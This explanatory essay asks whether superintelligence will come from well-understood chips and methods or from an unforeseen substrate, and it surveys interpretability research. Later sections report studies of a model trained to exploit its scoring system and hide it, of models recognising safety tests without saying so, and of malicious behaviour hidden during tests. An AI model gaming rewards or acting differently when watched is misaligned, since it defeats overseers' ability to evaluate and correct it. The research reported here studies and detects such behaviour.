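# Will superintelligence be built from technology engineers understand, or arise on a physical substrate nobody has foreseen?

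## The two claims and the questions they contain

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, from scientific research to persuasion. Several companies are trying to build one, and people who write about it disagree over what it will run on. Some expect it to be built with the chips and training methods that engineers already use. Others draw on several decades of writing about a "technological singularity" and expect a physical platform that nobody has thought of yet. The answer affects how much anyone can prepare, because people can study, cost and forecast a machine made from familiar parts but can do little of that when nobody can name the material.

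The substrate of a computation is the physical material and devices in which it takes place. A brain's substrate is living tissue. A computer's is mostly silicon, in the form of chips: small slices of crystal on which manufacturers pattern billions of microscopic switches, the transistors. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs loosely inspired by brain cells. Each artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a number w, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

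output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The w's are the weights. Training adjusts them automatically and repeatedly to improve the outputs, and the final weights determine what the network does. Thousands of neurons compute this sum in parallel, which amounts to multiplying very large tables of numbers. Ordinary computers can do this, but as *The long future of artificial intelligence* points out, engineers have also invented processors and coarser number formats to suit it. A chip made to do this arithmetic in bulk, such as a GPU or TPU, is called an accelerator.

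The formula doesn't depend on silicon. Any material that can multiply and add could in principle run the same network, so the question of method (how to make a machine intelligent) and the question of substrate (what to make it from) can have different answers.

### What each side expects

The known-technology claim is that builders will make superintelligence from hardware and methods that engineers already understand and could inspect. Much of the case for it is practical, since factories, data centres and trained staff exist for one kind of machine, and a company in a hurry will use what it can buy. Physics also seems to pose no obstacle. An article in Lawfare notes that no physical law keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones, and compares superintelligence with aircraft and nuclear weapons, which also seemed out of reach until people built them. Even Idle Words' *Superintelligence*,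 a critical talk from 2016, treats the hardware premise as modest, requiring only that smaller and faster hardware be possible in principle. But Kevin Kelly, at The Technium, disputes the assumption that people can make human intelligence in silicon.

The unforeseen-substrate claim is that superintelligence will arise on physical platforms nobody has yet imagined. Its best support comes from the history of computing. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) pointed out that computing power had kept growing as devices changed from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then far denser circuits. He saw no reason why flat silicon wafers should be the final stage. An engineer who worked with relays would have struggled to predict the microchip, and today's engineers may find it just as hard to predict what will replace it.

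Taken strictly, though, this claim allows no direct evidence for or against it, because nobody can test or price a device that nobody has described. History makes it plausible that such devices remain to be discovered, but it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would need one.

### What Vinge predicted

The obvious place to look for the second claim is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the singularity its best-known form. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he named four routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks and their users might wake up as a single entity. The link between person and computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might also improve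 the human intellect directly.

Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily over the previous few decades. Based on that trend, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

Vinge thought the world after superintelligence would be unknowable. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds greater than human would widen that gap again, and past that point "our models" of human affairs "must be discarded." Vinge also thought the event that sets this off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved." But the researchers he imagines protest that they were just tweaking some parameters. They are surprised by the behavior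 of a program they wrote, running on equipment they know.

Vinge addressed the substrate more directly when he considered what would happen if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most specialists then guessed. Engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips, and hardware progress would level off. In that case, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity." Someone who expected the Singularity to arise on an unimagined material would have had no reason to doubt it just because chip progress stalled. Vinge did sometimes consider substrates other than silicon, such as composite systems in which living tissue supplies abilities that nobody understands well enough to build, but living tissue is hardly an unimagined substrate.

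The unforeseen-substrate claim goes well beyond Vinge's essay. Vinge argued that we can't know what will happen after superintelligence arrives. The claim here is that we can't foresee the machine itself, which needs a separate argument.

Vinge reserved the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intellect. Without that, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. People have since used the word more loosely. Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) describes Altman applying it to the present.

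### Good's first machine and its successors

Vinge took the idea of a runaway from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but it doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how quickly anyone could manufacture it.

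Good treated the first machine differently from the later ones, a distinction that people who cite the explosion often leave out. To design the first one, he wrote, people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, and a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories would partly explain the network's behaviour. But designers might not need a detailed knowledge of meaning, because the network would largely take care of that if they chose its parameters correctly, which they would do by successive approximation.

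Good also guessed at the hardware, suggesting that the artificial neurons might carry tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the accuracy of the tuning serving as the strength of each connection. Nobody builds large neural networks that way now. His guess about the method has held up much better, although even the radio scheme was an extension of the electronics of his day.

Good declined to guess how the machines after the first would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He therefore held something close to the known-technology claim about the first ultraintelligent machine and something close to the opposite about its successors. These views are consistent, because the two claims conflict only when they concern the same machine. Much of the disagreement could be between people thinking of the first superintelligence and people thinking of machines several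 generations later.

### Who comes close to each claim today

Published statements that resemble the two claims are easier to find than the claims themselves. The nearest thing to an explicit known-technology claim comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was close to building "digital superintelligence", that the least likely part of the work was over, and that the insights behind the models of the time "will take us very far." His claim covers building superintelligence but not understanding it, since he lists as unsolved the problem of guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people want. He also suggests that AI might help researchers discover "new computing substrates." Like Good, Altman can expect familiar technology at the start and leave room for something else later.

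Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want work on superintelligence stopped, also take seriously the possibility that current methods could produce it. In a warning quoted by Lawfare, they say they expect a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" to kill everyone. The warning is conditional, so it is not a forecast that builders will succeed this way. They also deny that anyone understands the systems these methods produce, which they say engineers grow rather than craft.

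It is their opponents who make the inspectable half of the claim. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the trained network only predicts the next item in a sequence, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals, plan and act rely on "traditional, interpretable techniques." This is about as explicit as the claim gets, although it concerns the agents of the time, not a superintelligence. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because in many agents the trained network writes the plan and conventional code carries it out. An engineer can read all of that code without learning why the network chose that plan.

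IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* reports that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is "we can always just switch it off." Whatever its merits, this related view doesn't require engineers to understand the technology, because people can switch off a machine without knowing how it works.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, comes closest to the claim that superintelligence will arise on an unforeseen substrate. In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) tells readers looking for true machine intelligence to look to analogue computing, which works with continuous quantities such as voltages instead of discrete bits. He says the next revolution will bring machines "beyond programmable control." In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, he adds that people are already building analogue computers on a large scale and that nobody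 is organising it. However, his examples include search engines, social networks and live traffic maps, which all run on ordinary digital computers. Dyson holds that each of these systems, taken as a whole, works as an analogue computer, so the novelty lies in how standard parts interact.

### What "known" covers

The question is difficult partly because much hardware lies between "known technology" and "unforeseen substrate". Hardware falls into three classes. Established hardware means the digital silicon chips now made and used in large numbers. Experimental hardware works on known physics but exists only in laboratories, simulations or small deployments. Unimagined hardware is a substrate nobody has described, so anyone can say only that it must obey the limits that physical law sets for every computer.

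Most discussion of exotic machines concerns the middle class of substrates. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence might run on. He mentioned cultured brain tissue as one possibility, and suggested that forecasters consider molecular nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computing for the longer term. People had described all of these in some detail by 1998. If the first superintelligence ran on quantum processors, the known-technology claim would be hard to defend, but the substrate would still have been foreseen. Substrates also change class over time, since even the microchip was once unimagined.

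"Understand" has a similar ambiguity. It can mean working knowledge, which is knowing how to produce a thing and test that it works, or explanatory knowledge, which is knowing why it works, well enough to predict how it will behave in new conditions. A baker who knows that dough rises in a warm kitchen has working knowledge, but may not know what to do when a batch fails for an unfamiliar reason. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, makes nearly the same distinction. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) quotes the prize's summary, in which propositional knowledge shows why something works, while prescriptive knowledge consists of practical instructions, drawings or recipes. Inventors have achieved a lot with recipes, but recipes can lead to dead ends, as the economics site Econlib explains, because they do not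 show why the process works.

The known-technology claim requires engineers to have both working and explanatory knowledge. They need working knowledge to build a system from familiar chips and methods, and explanatory knowledge to forecast what it will do or to find out by inspection what it is about to do. Defenders of the claim can, without noticing, mistake evidence that engineers have plenty of working knowledge for evidence that they have explanatory knowledge.

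### Five questions

Once these distinctions are in place, the dispute breaks into questions that can have separate answers.

1. Must builders understand what they build? If working knowledge is enough, a superintelligence could come out of familiar parts and still astonish its makers, like the parameter-tweakers in Vinge's essay.

2. Is known technology enough? This depends on whether established hardware has the necessary power and whether present methods can make use of it. If the answer is no, a new substrate is one possible remedy. A new algorithm on the old chips is another.

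3. Could a new substrate arrive first? A better device would have to get out of the laboratory and into mass production before anyone succeeded with ordinary chips. For a device that nobody has described yet, someone would also have to think of it.

4. Would later systems move to a new substrate? Good and Altman both leave room for this. A yes here does no damage to the known-technology claim, provided that claim is about the first superintelligence only.

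5. What could people inspect? Vinge reports a disagreement with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement hopeless against a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. Their argument was about results. Checking a machine's circuits is a different job, and so is reading its weights, and a change of substrate could make one of these harder while leaving the others much as they were.

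## What engineers understand in today's AI systems, layer by layer

An AI system is a stack of layers, and engineers understand some layers far better than others. At the bottom, designers wire transistors into logic gates, then combine the gates with memory and a clock to make a processor. The processor runs programs, including the training procedure that produces a network's weights. The network uses those weights to turn a user's question into an answer. Because these are different layers, checking the chip's circuits is a separate job from reading the weights. Someone who calls AI familiar technology and someone who calls it a black box can both be right if they mean different layers.

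### How designers make a gate predictable

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. Physicists have good equations for it, so an engineer can calculate roughly how a new design will behave before anyone makes it. But no two transistors are made exactly alike, and each one's behaviour shifts slightly with heat and nearby electrical activity. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an undergraduate course text, treats this noise as unavoidable, though engineers can predict how large it will be.

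The same text uses a photograph to show the damage noise can do. Suppose a circuit represents the picture as a stream of voltages, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and values in between for greys. The stream passes through a chain of blocks, some of which copy the voltage while an even number invert it, so the picture should come out unchanged. Instead it comes out blurred, because each block adds a small error. Later blocks cannot detect these errors, since a slightly wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different grey. The errors therefore accumulate, and the picture gets worse as the system gets larger.

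Digital design avoids this by reducing those voltages to two values. Anything below a low threshold counts as 0, anything above a high threshold counts as 1, and designers must not rely on what happens in between. Gates must also meet a stricter standard for the voltages they send than for those they accept. For example, if a gate must send less than 0.1 volts for a 0, and the next gate accepts anything under 0.3 volts as a 0, then 0.2 volts of noise on the wire does no harm.

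The second gate then sends out a clean 0 or 1, so errors don't accumulate. The University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation* lists this restoring of the voltage at every logical step among the foundations of the field. Restoring the voltage requires amplification. According to a lecture from MIT (2023), a gate needs a gain above 1, meaning a small change at the input can produce a larger change at the output.

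Once gates behave this well, engineers can reason about them without thinking about electrons. A gate with three inputs has eight possible input patterns, so an eight-row table can list all its outputs, and a time limit specifies how long the output can take to settle. As MIT OpenCourseWare shows, if designers connect such gates without loops, the behaviour of the whole circuit follows from the behaviour of the parts. An engineer can work out each gate's output and feed it to the next, and the slowest path gives the total delay. The same reasoning applies to ten gates or a billion. Engineers can therefore predict how a circuit will respond to an input nobody has tried, which is what explanatory knowledge requires.

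In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson explained that designers generally break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and then repeat the process with larger parts. Without these restrictions, a designer would have to handle the equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at once. Thompson wrote this after using artificial evolution to produce a circuit that was not built this way.

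The restrictions rule out much of what silicon can do besides switching. A logic gate is a small group of amplifying transistors, but designers limit it to 0 and 1. Engineers understand chips so well partly because they avoid building kinds they wouldn't understand.

### Clocks, programs and portable weights

The ban on loops can't be absolute, because a circuit has to feed its output back into its input to store a bit. Designers confine the loops to small storage cells and add a clock. At each tick the cells take in new values, and between ticks the loop-free logic computes the next ones. As long as signals have time to get through the slowest path in the logic before the next tick, an engineer can work out the state of the entire processor one tick at a time.

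Chips can still behave unpredictably. A stray particle of radiation can flip a stored bit. Design errors also reach customers, because a chip with billions of transistors has too many possible states to test them all. But when engineers discover a design error, they can normally find the gates responsible.

Programs are the next layer above the circuits. Chip designers give programmers a fixed list of instructions, such as add, multiply, store and jump, and define each one only by its effect on 0s and 1s. A program therefore runs the same way on any chip that carries out the same list, no matter how the chip's makers built the transistors. This separation of hardware from software is why a programmer can spend a whole career without learning any semiconductor physics.

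The separation is slightly less complete for neural networks, because accelerators round their numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, and two types of chip may add them in different orders. Occasionally the difference changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer changes with it. Engineers know exactly why this happens and can prevent it by fixing the order and the rounding rules, though this usually slows the computation.

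A company can move a network's weights from one make of accelerator to another and, apart from rounding differences, still have the same network. An engineer could therefore understand a chip completely and learn almost nothing about what the network running on it will do, so using familiar chips wouldn't by itself make superintelligence easy to inspect. Moving the network to a less familiar digital chip also wouldn't make the network any harder to understand.

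Ordinary software is usually easier to explain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a video-game character speaks a line, or a delivery app offers to add a tip, because a person programmed it to. Large programs still surprise the people who maintain them, but an engineer can usually trace what a program did to particular lines of code, then read and change them.

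The program that runs a neural network is conventional in this sense. Its core is short because it only has to apply the neuron formula repeatedly, and an engineer can explain every line. The network may be able to recall facts about Texas, write rhymes and find bugs, but the program contains no instructions for doing so, and whatever makes these abilities possible is in the weights.

### One step of training

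The training procedure is also a conventional program, and a person can follow it with a pencil. Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input x to make a prediction:

prediction = wx

Let w start at 0.5. The training example has x = 2, and the right answer, the target, is 3. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 2. Training needs a measure of how bad that is, and a common choice is the square of the difference:

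error = (wx − target)² = (1 − 3)² = 4

Next the procedure works out how the error would change if w changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and calculus supplies the formula:

gradient = 2x(wx − target) = 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8

The minus sign means that raising w would lower the error. The procedure moves w in that direction by the gradient times a small number, the step size. With a step size of 0.05:

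new w = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

The prediction is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the error has dropped from 4 to (1.8 − 3)² = 1.44. Another step takes w to 1.14 and the error to about 0.52. In this toy case an engineer can foresee the whole course of training. Each step reduces the gap between w and its final value of 1.5 to 60% of what it was, and a step size above 0.25 would overshoot so far that the error would grow.

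With a second weight, the result of training can depend on the starting weights. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with inputs of 2 and 1 and the same target of 3. Many pairs of weights now give exactly the right answer, and the starting point determines which pair training finds. If both weights start at 0, they end at 1.2 and 0.6. If both start at 0.5, they end at 1.1 and 0.8. For a new input of 1 and 3, the first network predicts 3.0 and the second predicts 3.5. Nobody chose this difference, and the training error doesn't reveal it because it is zero for both networks.

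Engineers train a large language model, which has billions of weights, on an enormous body of text, usually to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each training step uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient for every weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly. The process repeats with the next batch, for many thousands of steps. How far any one weight moves depends on the current values of the others. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose the network's layout, the text, the measure of error and the step size, but they don't choose the weights.

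Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow these systems. Amodei says the same, crediting the idea to Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and compares developers to gardeners, who can choose the species and put up a trellis but don't decide where each leaf will go. The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer can print out every weight, while a gardener can't see every molecule in a plant. In principle, the developer could also record every step of the training and replay it exactly. But developers lack a short explanation of why the finished weights work, one that would have let them predict what the network would do. Anthropic's summary of its research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

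### Why the weights are hard to read

Interpretability research tries to supply such an account. It started with the reasonable hope that each artificial neuron might stand for one recognisable thing. Amodei recalls that between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image-recognition networks found neurons like this. One responded to cars, and the researchers could see that it drew on neurons that detected wheels and checked that the wheels were below the car.

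Neurons in language models turned out to be harder to interpret. A few had clear meanings, but most responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Training doesn't reward a network for being legible, so there's no reason for it to keep concepts separate.

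Researchers made progress by borrowing a method from signal processing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the signals inside the first as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, called features, match ideas that people recognise. One stood for hedging or hesitating, another for musical genres that express discontent. Researchers can also turn features up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

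Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. According to Amodei, even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case those features covered perhaps 3% of them. He hoped for something like a medical scan for AI and bet that it would arrive within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which begins in a few weeks.

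### Following one answer through a model

A list of features shows what a model represents but not the steps it takes to get from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

The researchers couldn't trace the steps from prompt to answer in the original network, because its neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. So they trained a replacement that imitates the network using 30 million features in place of neurons. For each prompt, they added corrections wherever the replacement didn't match the original. They then calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the final word, discarded the weak influences, and sorted the remaining features into labelled groups by hand. This produced a diagram of the steps, which they call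 an attribution graph. Because the diagram describes the replacement, it's only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppressed a group of features in the original and checked whether the answer changed as they expected from the diagram.

The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state to find the capital, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to produce the capital of California.

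Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the model began the second line, and by altering them they could change how the line ended. They had expected the model, which produces one word at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the method missed some of the features.

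The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even in those the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the corrections, and the method doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words.

A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. The interpretability company Goodfire then tried to reproduce part of the work. The best replacement model in Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* had a token accuracy of 59%, reassuringly in line with Anthropic's results. But a replacement model that gets about two tokens in five wrong is a rough guide to the original, so the corrections are necessary.

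### What the 2026 methods can read

Labelling features by hand takes skilled people a lot of time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to do it instead. This should let researchers study many more prompts, although Barez and colleagues warn that an automatic labeller with a systematic fault will repeat it across every feature it handles. Faster labelling also doesn't make the replacement model more faithful.

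A bolder approach asks a language model to describe another model's internal signals in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models as a pair. One takes a list of numbers from inside the target model and writes a description. Its partner sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers come close to the originals, so the description has to carry real information about them. The score compares the pair's error with that of a crude method that always guesses the average signal:

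score = 1 − (error of the pair ÷ error of guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the finished pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8. A fair part of that score may reflect what an outsider could guess by reading the same text, so it does not mean that 60–80% of the model has been explained. Before the main training, the researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read passages of text and imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the point where each one stopped. Training the pair on these guesses, which used none of the model's internal signals, typically brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

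Still, the method has helped with practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, on thin evidence, well before it wrote a foreign word. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

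They also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents. However, when the researchers took signals from a later layer of the network, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but not the idea that connected them.

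The descriptions contain many false statements. They may quote a sentence that isn't in the text, or name a particular king when the passage only discusses the dynasty. Broad themes are right more often than details, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat through training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited the couplet, they changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the difference back into the model. The couplet's ending changed as intended about half the time. The method is also slow because it writes about 500 tokens for each signal, and using it on a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. A description can indicate that "rabbit" is present in the signals, but it doesn't reveal the algorithm the network used to arrive at it.

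In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a simpler instrument, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes in full. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the signals there would change the words the model goes on to produce. They average the results over a thousand varied prompts to get a fixed conversion table for that layer. They use the table to turn the signals at any moment into a ranked list of words that the model is poised to use, whether or not it ever does. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer.

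These words appear to matter to the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lists sometimes included "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had represented the scenario as a test. Removing those signals could bring out malicious behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed.

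But the instrument covers only part of the network. It finds only concepts that fit in a single token, its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and it cannot read most of the model's features. The paper describes the readable features as a small, privileged set on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing."

### How much that amounts to

These tools are clearly better than those of early 2025. Researchers have gone from studying selected examples to auditing commercial models before release, and the tools have revealed faults that developers then traced. But no comparable figure has replaced "about a quarter of prompts", partly because researchers measure success differently for each method. Anthropic also produced most of the leading results by studying its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

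Barez and colleagues from many institutions conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. One of their concerns is the reliance on replacements, because two networks can give the same answers by different routes. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception in the replacement therefore can't conclude that the original has none. Another problem is that training replacement features can take thousands of hours of accelerator time, even for a model with nine billion weights, which is small by current standards.

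They also give an example that suggests patient work alone may not be enough. Researchers trained small networks to carry out group operations, a well-understood kind of mathematics, and one team published an explanation of how the networks did it. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. A third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them. Experts needed three attempts to explain small networks whose task they understood perfectly, so they have little reason to expect the first explanation of a frontier model to be final.

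Even so, researchers understand some of what the weights do. The Sacramento experiment worked because they had correctly identified something inside the network. But they don't know how much they still can't explain.

### Behaviour, and the reach of "technology we understand"

Behaviour is the top layer, and developers study it mostly by testing. They give a model thousands of tasks and count how often it succeeds, refuses or does something harmful. The results predict behaviour fairly well on similar tasks in similar conditions, but much less reliably in unfamiliar conditions. They can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

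There is some evidence for that last possibility. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and looked for signs that the model had recognised a test. On 10 of them, such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The measurement is crude, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript. On one evaluation, a blackmail scenario, it missed suspicions that the model had written down. Still, the results suggest that developers who rely on written reasoning alone will overlook some cases.

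"Technology we understand" therefore describes transistors, gates, clocked circuits and conventional programs, which engineers can build and explain well enough to predict what they'll do with new inputs. It also describes the training procedure, but not the network it produces. Engineers can calculate any single training step and often estimate how far the average error will fall, but they can't predict from either which abilities or habits the finished network will have. They know very well how to produce and use the weights, and they can usefully measure the network's behaviour, but they can explain only scattered parts of how the weights produce it.

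Engineers understand less about the parts of an AI system where people stop imposing structure. Chip designers divide a system into parts and limit how the parts interact. Training adjusts a network's weights in whatever way lowers the error, and any weight can affect almost any other. Some researchers are trying to impose similar limits on networks, for instance by forcing most of the weights to zero so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. But Barez and colleagues point out that deployed systems still use conventional dense networks, without any such structure built in.

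Even for today's AI systems, whether the known-technology claim holds depends on what its terms mean. The hardware clearly qualifies. The systems also use "methods engineers already understand" if that means the recipe for making them. Engineers "could inspect" the systems if that means reading their numbers, which are all available to the developer, but they can't tell from those numbers what a system is about to do. Companies have built the systems despite this limit.

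## Whether a thing must be understood before it can be built

Nobody designed the weights of today's AI systems, and developers can explain only part of what those weights do. But superintelligence would be a much bigger achievement, and some writers argue that people will never build it without first working out a science of intelligence. If they are right, it is much easier to defend the claim that superintelligence will be built from technology engineers understand, because its builders would already know a lot about why it works.

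### The complexity brake

The best-known argument that intelligence must be understood before it can be built is "The Singularity Isn't Near", which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity in about 2045, largely by extending the exponential growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves objected that faster computers only run the same software faster. In an extract reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" that would set off a singularity.

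Allen and Greaves also expected understanding of the brain to come slowly. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They said brain science consists of long spells of laboratory work and occasional, unpredictable insights, so they saw no reason to expect it to advance as fast as computer chips.

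AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument step by step, including the workarounds Allen and Greaves tried to rule out. One is to copy a brain without understanding it. A scan wouldn't be enough for this, because it records only structure, and a working copy also needs a model of how each part behaves. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate flight because it doesn't show how the parts work together. Another workaround is to build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought complexity would slow that down too, since AI research also seemed to advance irregularly.

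*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites work by economists suggesting that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. Progress can continue at the same rate if the number of researchers grows fast enough, but each advance takes more work.

Most of this evidence concerns how long a science of cognition will take. AI Impacts thought Allen and Greaves hadn't settled even that, because they offered no measure of how far brain science had come or had to go. Allen and Greaves gave much less support for their other premise, that nobody can build the software without that science. If engineers can get the software some other way, it doesn't matter how slowly the science advances.

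Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month, and mostly disputed how complicated the brain is. Its design can't contain more information than the genome, he argued. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four letters and so takes two bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

Much of the human genome repeats, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes, with roughly half of that relevant to the brain, which is less than many commercial programs contain. He also pointed out that people can model an organ without modelling every detail. An artificial pancreas reproduces what the insulin-producing cells do, but not the machinery inside them.

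Kurzweil's 50 million bytes leave out the chemistry of the living cell, without which the genome does not work. A short program can also produce something hard to explain, as the programs that train neural networks do. His calculation therefore gives little reason to think that researchers will soon understand the brain, but some reason to think that a short procedure could produce intelligence before anyone understands the result. This is a better objection to Allen and Greaves than the one he was making.

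*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts years of failed attempts to understand intelligence, followed by success once researchers found ways to grow AI systems instead. Allen and Greaves were right that the science would come slowly, but AI developers didn't wait for it. Getting from today's systems to superintelligence may still require a theory, but that claim needs its own argument, because developers have already produced software that converses, translates and writes programs without a deep science of cognition.

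### Dyson's loophole

In *The Third Law*, George Dyson (2019) starts from nearly the opposite view, that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Combined with Allen and Greaves's premise, this would make AI impossible, since builders would need an understanding that nobody could have. Dyson rejects the premise, writing that his law has a loophole: "It is entirely possible to build something without understanding it." The fact that nobody understands intelligence is therefore no reason to feel safe from superhuman machines.

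Dyson offers no proof of the law, and the chess computer Deep Blue is a possible counterexample. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, and *If Anyone Builds It* points out that engineers can inspect any piece of its code and see what that piece contributes. Yet it played chess at a superhuman level. Dyson could reply that chess is too narrow to count as intelligent behaviour, but then the law depends heavily on how he defines intelligent behaviour.

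The answer also depends on what "understand" means, because an explanation can leave out most of a system and still predict what people need to know. *If Anyone Builds It* gives two examples. Chemists understand fire, though nobody can predict where every ember from a burning log will land. A model of the gears in a car's differential predicts very precisely how they turn while their teeth mesh, but it doesn't cover what happens once the teeth wear down.

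Alongside his own principle, Dyson lists one he credits to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, that an effective control system must be as complex as whatever it controls. The same objection applies to it. A thermostat is much simpler than a house full of moving air, and works well because it only has to control the temperature.

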